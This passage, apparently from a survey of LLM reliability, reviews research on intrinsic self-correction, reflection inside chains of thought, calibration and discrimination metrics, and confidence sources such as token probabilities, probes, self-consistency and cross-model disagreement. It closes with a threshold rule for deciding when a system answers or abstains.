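The first well-known work on self-critique dates from 2022 and 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have one model write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it using the feedback. The feedback prompt includes examples that show the model how to point to a particular phrase and suggest a particular change. All earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, and feedback and revision repeat for up to four rounds. In one example, a program added the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 would give the sum directly, and the next draft used the formula.

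Across seven tasks, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4 gained 30 points when it had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, where a missing word is easy to spot. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT responded to 94% of the mathematics answers with "everything looks good", so the method usually failed because the model didn't notice errors. Mathematics scores rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

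*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that can attempt a task several times. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and it sees up to three of these notes when it tries again. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the notes raised accuracy by eight percentage points more than showing the agent only its previous attempt.

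But the agents in these tests did not have to notice their own failures. In the household simulation, a fixed rule triggered a note when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. On the Wikipedia questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

### The dispute over self-correction

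Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without that help. They called revision with no outside feedback *intrinsic self-correction*. In one version of their test, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, for two rounds:

| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops at a right answer | Model decides |
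|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, Wikipedia questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, so a model that retries only its wrong answers can improve just by picking another option. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told which answers were wrong, it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options looked relevant and that asking the model to review an answer pushed it towards a different one. They tested GPT-4 on at most 200 questions per benchmark, so some of its smaller drops in accuracy could be due to chance.

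Huang and colleagues also questioned how earlier studies had measured the gains. Self-critique uses several model calls, so a fair comparison gives the other method the same number. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's mathematics over two rounds scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. *Self-Refine*'s gain on the sentence-writing task arose because the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt had. Revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single response scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

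Tyen and colleagues investigated which part of self-correction was failing. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on five tasks, including word sorting, and had the first error in each marked, if there was one. For four of the tasks, the people marking errors had no special expertise, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

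To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which of its steps was wrong, but not why. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding errors was the main bottleneck. The comparison supports that conclusion, but most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model had been told which step to redo, so repair was not reliable either.

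Later work found the same weakness in locating errors. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first mistake in a student's solution even when they were given a correct solution.

A model may also detect a fault that it can't describe. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise texts, judge whether a summary was flawed, describe the flaw and revise the summary. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the setting was a video game, and the revision named the game, *Minecraft*.

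These critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their ability to describe flaws did not clearly catch up with their ability to tell that a summary was flawed. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that the models had relevant knowledge they did not express. A judgement that an answer is flawed doesn't show what to revise unless it describes the flaw, but a system can still use it to withhold the answer or start again.

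### Revision by 29 newer models

The largest recent test of intrinsic self-correction is Zhang's September 2026 study of 29 open models. It covers the benchmarks BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, where models judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

Some changes were very large. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4%. The rise may not reflect better reasoning. Three other models began with the same accuracy, 84.77%, which is almost certainly the score for answering "no" to every question. A model could therefore gain nearly 28 points just by answering "no" more often.

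The gains on GSM8K should also be interpreted with caution. Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% before revision, although the much older GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on the same benchmark in 2023. Tight length limits and strict answer formats probably account for much of this gap, and a second response can then raise accuracy by finishing or reformatting an answer. Scores also depend on the rule for accepting a revision. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% under a rule that kept the first answer by default, but 0% when Zhang scored the answers in its second responses directly. Under a similar rule, Olmo-3-7B got the same 533 problems right before and after revision.

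The wording of the request also changes the result. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ questions. One was neutral, two urged the model to keep its answer, and two urged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Stronger encouragement to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can revise in general.

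An obvious remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained simple classifiers, or gates, to decide this from features of the first answer, such as its format and the probabilities the model gave it. The results were mixed:

| Model and benchmark | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
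| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, the gate turned a loss for Qwen2.5-7B into a gain. For Llama-3.1-8B it added almost nothing to what revision achieved alone, and for the last two models it blocked useful revisions. A good gate has to predict whether a revision will help, not just whether the answer is wrong, because the model may get it wrong again.

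Zhang also chose, for each model and benchmark, whether to keep every answer, revise every answer, or use the gate. Accuracy was still lower than that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang treats all the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions that were not used to develop it.

### Which tasks benefit

Like verification, self-critique should work best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) on newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The task with the easiest answers to check was SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses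 one at a time.

Revision improved all five models on SAT and removed about two-thirds of their errors on average. The gains were smaller and less regular on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates of recovery (wrong answers corrected) and harm (right answers spoiled) show why:

| Task | First answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate | After revision |
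|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On SAT, the model corrected most of its errors and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it seemed to be choosing again more than finding mistakes. It abandoned more than three-quarters of its right answers, and accuracy rose only because there were so many wrong answers to change.

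The SAT result is a clear advance on the GPT-4 of 2023, which rejected nearly all its correct graph colourings when it checked them. But a short program can check a SAT solution perfectly, so a system doesn't need self-critique for that task. The result is more useful as a sign that newer models might check explicit requirements that no existing program can check, such as a user's list of conditions for a document. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing. They also did not compare revision with other ways of using the extra model calls, an omission that Huang and colleagues had criticised, among other problems, in earlier work.

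The strongest models in the study gained less. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on BBEH's open questions. It had fewer errors left to fix and may already correct itself while reasoning.

A model can also revise too readily when a task has no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved on this game, so the problem was specific to one model and task. A very high revision rate is a useful warning sign because a system can measure it without knowing which answers are right.

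On open-ended tasks, a model can fail to fix its answer even when something else finds the fault. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new trick questions of a kind used in psychology. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Each new question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published question.

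Only 59 of the first 256 questions met the rules. Three other model calls identified the failures, and the model then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because only failed questions got another attempt. In 81% of the failures the researchers classified, the model later repeated the same type of fault.

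The model's own written advice did little to stop it from repeating the same type of fault. When a second attempt failed, the model repeated the original type of fault 89% of the time after a plain request to try again, and about 84% of the time with the advice. Some repetition would happen by chance if one type of fault was very common. The exact rates are also uncertain because the model judges agreed only moderately with human judges.

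### Critique inside a chain of thought

Reasoning models often recheck their work in the long *chain of thought* that they write before their final answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this changes the answer. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every place where a solution reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

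In one study, researchers defined a reflection as the text between one possible answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. Usually, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

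A check on a right answer should confirm it, so a high rate of confirmation is not a fault in itself. The number of errors the reflections removed is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, at its first possible answer, its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it continued. Continuing removed about a fifth of the errors but used 43% more tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be. As a compromise, a system can use a classifier to predict which problems need more reflection. With this method, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens than normal and its accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

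The method also misses some self-correction. If a model catches a slip before it has reached any answer, Kang and colleagues count the correction as part of the first attempt. Their results show that going back over a finished answer seldom changes it, but don't show whether checking earlier in the reasoning helps.

Models trained to reason at length, with reflection, are much more accurate than models that are not, but Kang and colleagues found that training on reflective text helps mainly by improving the first answer. They trained two small models on sets of correct solutions cut off after the first, second, and up to the sixth possible answer, with the same total amount of text in each set. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later reflection for only 0.3.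 This may be because a solution with more reflections shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

Training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer was corrected, from none to all. After a wrong answer, a trained model's chance of getting its next answer right stayed between about 4% and 6%. Other training methods aim at self-correction directly.

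### Corrections that do not appear in the text

A written chain of thought doesn't fully record how a model handles errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four small open models and let them continue. In one case, the mistake led the model to conclude $20 at the end of its reasoning, but it then gave the correct final answer of $18 without ever mentioning an error.

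Three of the four models were smaller ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K problems with an inserted mistake, they silently recovered in this way in 55% to 78% of cases and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected itself in writing.

The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh. To test these explanations, the researchers wrote new problems, hid the question from the model before it gave its final answer, and made the answer begin by referring to the earlier reasoning. Silent recovery still occurred in each test.

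They then looked for the mechanism in the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For 1,000 problems, they recorded activations while a model wrote a correct final answer, once after sound reasoning and once after reasoning with an inserted mistake. They call the average difference between the two sets of activations the *critique vector*. When they translated it into the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "Wait", "Nope" and "However".

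Adding this vector to the activations, or subtracting it, changed how well the models recovered from mistakes. On GSM8K problems with inserted mistakes, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This is evidence that the vector affects recovery rather than just correlating with it. Adding the vector also raised Qwen3-4B's success at locating errors in Tyen and colleagues' collection from 52% to 56%. But it sometimes made models find errors in correct solutions, so the vector may partly represent a general tendency to report errors.

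The models rarely recovered from their own errors. When a model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion without interference, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases, and in none for some combinations of model and benchmark. Planted errors are probably easier to catch because, unlike most of the model's own errors, they are things it would rarely write, so they conflict with its own calculation. Tests with planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will catch real ones.

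The critique vector accordingly did much less on ordinary problems. On MATH-500, adding it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. On the 30 competition problems of the 2024 AIME, two models each solved one more problem and two showed no change. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems rose more, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but it had scored 96% on GSM8K in another of Phan and colleagues' tests, so the low starting point probably reflects how they ran this one. They suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips does not transfer well to competition problems, where a model more often fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

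## How a model's confidence is obtained and measured

A model that cannot correct a wrong answer may still contain some information about whether the answer is wrong. A system can turn that information into a confidence figure, usually a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. The figure can come from the probabilities behind the answer, the model's own statement, agreement among repeated answers, a second model, or the numbers inside the network. These sources differ in the computation and access they need and in the errors they miss.

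### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good a model's confidence scores are. Calibration is how closely the scores match how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how reliably right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, so that larger groups count for more. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

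| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 30 points |

The error is (4 × 15 + 4 × 10 + 2 × 30) / 10, which is 16 points, or 0.16. The model's average confidence is 64% and its accuracy is 60%. Comparing only these averages would give an error of four points, because the overconfidence in the first two rows and the underconfidence in the third partly cancel out.

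The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The six right and four wrong answers in the example form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 11 pairs and ties in eight, so the AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63.

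Now suppose the model had assigned 60% confidence to every answer. Six of its ten answers are right, so its calibration error would be zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because identical figures can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model that also got six of ten right might assign 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its AUROC would be 1, although its average confidence would be almost 39 points too high. A correction learned from other questions could repair the second model's figures, but no correction can help the first model, because its figures are all the same.

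The *Brier score* combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.256. The one that always gives 60% confidence scores slightly better, at 0.24, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Probabilities of the output tokens

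The way to estimate a model's confidence that takes the least computation is to use the probability the model gave each token of its answer. Developers often combine these probabilities by taking their geometric mean. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 0.6. This requires no extra model call, but the company that runs the model has to reveal the probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could not use this method with GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because they did not have access to the probabilities.

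The probability a model assigns to an answer measures how likely it was to write those words, which can differ from how likely they are to be true. A model that reliably gives the correct date may divide its probability between "7 June" and "June 7", so its confidence in the date appears low.

The training that turns a raw model into an assistant can worsen calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after this training on about 22,000 factual questions. Their calibration error rose from 0.02–0.10 to 0.26–0.40. Wrong answers to which the models assigned a probability of at least 95% rose from less than 1% of all answers to 2.5–9.3%.

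Part of the increase came from the chat format that assistants use. When Huang and colleagues removed it from three trained models, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their raw versions. These multiples are uncertain because confident errors by one model, Qwen3-8B, rose 35-fold in one comparison and tenfold in another. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in leading models.

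### Asking the model

A system can also show a model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token "True". Researchers call this probability P(True). The method avoids the problem of alternative wordings because the model chooses between only two replies. It needs a second call to the model as well as access to token probabilities. As with other self-checks, a model with a false belief will probably accept an answer based on that belief.

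The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the model generates the number like any other text, so the number matches the model's accuracy only as far as training has made it do so. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. It also cites a 2023 finding by Xiong and colleagues that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models.

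*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could hardly know, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, although it was among the newest. Its stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%.

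ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so larger models may have scored better partly because they knew more of the answers.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models. In one test they had to read values from images of charts and tables:

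| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident by more than a point, and only Gemini was clearly overconfident. Gemini did worse on the one-step questions than on the two-step ones, so something other than difficulty probably caused some of its errors. The test had only 34 underlying questions, and most models answered nearly all of them correctly, so it gives little evidence about whether their confidence falls when they are wrong.

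Harder tests give larger calibration errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 study, had models fill gaps in proofs and reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 41% of the time, so a model can be fairly well calibrated without being accurate. The models differed more when they expressed the highest level of confidence, with errors of 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. On questions about little-known facts, Zong and colleagues measured an error of 0.17 for GPT-5 mini. The calibration error on one kind of question therefore does not reliably predict the error on another.

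*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, newer models' verdicts agree better with their stated confidence. The verdict and the stated confidence come from the same model, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence score that researchers extract from a model may not affect the model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to answer or abstain. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, which answered without reasoning at length first.

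Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option and corrected it by *temperature scaling*, which divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant. They chose the constant using 1,000 other questions, and it made the probabilities less extreme. In a separate call, the model then saw its answer and rated the chance that it was correct, using a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

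The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7%. Its corrected confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. When the researchers instead told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given level, raising that level made them abstain more.

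That instruction changed the threshold for abstaining but not the confidence itself, so the link between confidence and abstention was still only a correlation. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers intervened directly in Gemma's activations. They calculated the difference between its average activations for 25 correct answers given with high confidence and 25 given with low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, compared with about 28% with no intervention. Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence push.

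The experiment shows that changing these activations changes whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear whether they represent only confidence in the answer. The researchers ranked the answers by how far Gemma's confidence in its best option exceeded its confidence in abstaining, so the difference in activations may partly capture a tendency to abstain. If so, adding or subtracting that difference would change abstention almost by definition.

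Kumaran and colleagues also measured how good the two confidence figures were. The calibration error was 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03–0.11 for the corrected probabilities. This comparison favours the probabilities, because only they had been through a correction. The supplementary results allow a fairer one:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, corrected | AUROC |
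|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.16–0.27 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.24–0.39 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.63–0.75 |

Before correction, the probabilities were no better calibrated overall than the stated figures. Correction fixed the calibration of both, but stated confidence was still worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. After correction, GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.001 but an AUROC of only 0.55, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but almost useless for picking out errors, much like the model that gives 60% confidence every time.

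Stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. The two measures appear to reflect partly different information inside the model, and both affected whether these models abstained.

### A classifier that reads the model's activations

A system can also estimate confidence from the model's activations instead of its outputs. Developers collect questions with known answers, let the model respond, and record its activations at the last token of each response. They then train a small neural network, often called a *probe*, to predict from these activations whether the response is right. Running the probe takes very little compute, but building it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong.

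A probe may learn features of its training questions that do not carry over to other subjects. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained probes on either a general trivia set or a science set. On the hardest kind of error to detect, the AUROC was 0.75–0.86 when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions and 0.69–0.79 when they came from the other set.

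A probe's results may also depend on when it reads the model. Kumaran and colleagues read Gemma's activations just before it chose an option and predicted whether the choice would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The activations predicted the model's confidence much better than its correctness, so they gave little sign of containing information about correctness that was missing from the confidence figures.

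### Agreement among repeated answers

A model can give different answers when asked the same question several times. A system can use the share of answers that match the most common one as its confidence in that answer. If eight of ten answers are "Daegu", the confidence is 80%. This method requires several calls to the model but no access to its internals.

For free-text answers, the system first has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic entropy* puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups, where *p* is the share of samples in each group. For ten samples, it is 0 if all mean the same thing, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all differ in meaning. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, but it can also arise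 when a question has many good answers, such as a request for a book recommendation.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement among a model's answers as a measure of its confidence. The study used 265,000 answers, with 50 from a model for each question. On GPQA's four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

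Written reasoning made agreement more reliable. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% when it did not. Some of the agreement came from a bias toward options in certain positions, which shuffling the options can reduce. These models are from 2025, but Ding reports the same overconfidence in a smaller, exploratory check on three newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7.

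A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer just because the model favours it. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.8 each time, about 40 of 50 samples will contain it. Taking 500 samples would only estimate that probability more precisely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the agreement such preferences explain. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. The simulations reproduced 81–93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong answers on GPQA and 59–78% on competition mathematics. For five open models, they reproduced practically all of it.

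### Errors that repeat every time

Confidence based on agreement therefore has a blind spot, since it treats a stable false belief as knowledge. Tan and colleagues measured how large this blind spot is. They call an error *self-consistent* if a model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. They then tested how well several methods separated right answers from these errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The figures are AUROCs for four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the two question sets:

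| Source of confidence | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, plus another on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best when errors varied between samples and the worst when they repeated. It cannot detect repeated errors because, by definition, all the samples fall into one group and the entropy is zero. Some right answers vary between samples, so the method can rate them as less certain than the errors and score below 0.5.

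The other methods do not depend on repeated samples, but they also got worse. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time usually assigns it a high probability and accepts it as correct when asked. The probe got worse by the least, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the model's outputs do not.

Larger models do not seem to avoid the problem. Within two families of open models, varied errors became much rarer as size increased, while repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in current leading models.

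Training a model as an assistant may make the blind spot larger. In Huang and colleagues' tests of raw and trained models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before this training and 0.51 after. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that a trained model had got wrong with high confidence, 68% of the false answers persisted.

### Disagreement with a second model

When a model repeats an error across its answers, a second model that doesn't make the same error can reveal it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from several models using only their text. A program scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. It then averages the similarity among the first model's own answers and, separately, their similarity to the other models' answers.

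Suppose the first average is 0.95 and the second is 0.40. The model's uncertainty, judged only by its own answers, is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which looks very safe. Its total uncertainty is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The difference of 0.55 is the part that can be detected only by using the other models.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used ten answers. Total uncertainty identified errors better. The extra term was most useful when a model's own answers agreed closely, which is where semantic entropy fails. It works best for questions with one right answer, because good answers to open-ended tasks can differ too.

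Another method takes less computation because the second model does not write anything. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), the second model receives the question and the first model's answer, and a program records the probability the second model gives each token of that answer. The *cross-model perplexity* is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a mean of 0.05 gives a perplexity of 20. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B gave "1942" a low probability, which correctly marked the answer as suspect.

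On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be much stronger. With OLMo-7B answering and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B reading, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

Cross-model perplexity can also do worse than the first model's own probabilities. When Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions and Qwen2.5-7B read the answers, cross-model perplexity scored 0.77, while Llama's own perplexity on them scored 0.89. A second model that lacks the relevant fact may give a right answer as low a probability as a wrong one. Gorbett and Jana tested only small models, and the method needs access to the second model's token probabilities.

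The rate at which two models share an error depends on which questions are counted. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The second figure leaves out every question that one of the two models got right, which are the questions where a second model helps most. Neither figure helps a system recognise a shared error when it occurs. If two models learned from the same outdated pages that food labels must list eight allergens, both will answer "eight" and their disagreement will be close to zero.

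## Using confidence to decide whether to answer

A system usually compares an answer's confidence score with a threshold and gives the answer only if the score is high enough. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a right one.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than 0 only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the system should abstain below that level. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and 90% for λ = 9. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is 0%, and the system should always guess.

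Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy and reduces coverage. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with perfectly calibrated confidence. It gives 98% confidence to 400 answers, 92% to 200, 80% to 200 and 40% to the last 200. The last three columns show the total points for different penalties:

| Lowest confidence released | Coverage | Accuracy | λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
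| 98% | 40% | 98.0% | 392 | 368 | 320 |
| 92% | 60% | 96.0% | 576 | 504 | **360** |
| 80% | 80% | 92.0% | 736 | **544** | 160 |
| 40% | 100% | 81.6% | **816** | 264 | −840 |

The best policy changes with the penalty, as the formula predicts. Answers at 80% confidence are worth releasing when λ = 3, because they are above the 75% threshold, but not when λ = 9.

The rule works only if the confidence figures are good. If the model had given its last 200 answers 95% confidence, the system would have released them all, and with λ = 3 it would have scored 264 instead of 544. It would also have scored 264 if the model had given every answer 81.6% confidence. That figure is calibrated, but it doesn't help the system choose which answers to withhold.

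### Tests that reward guessing

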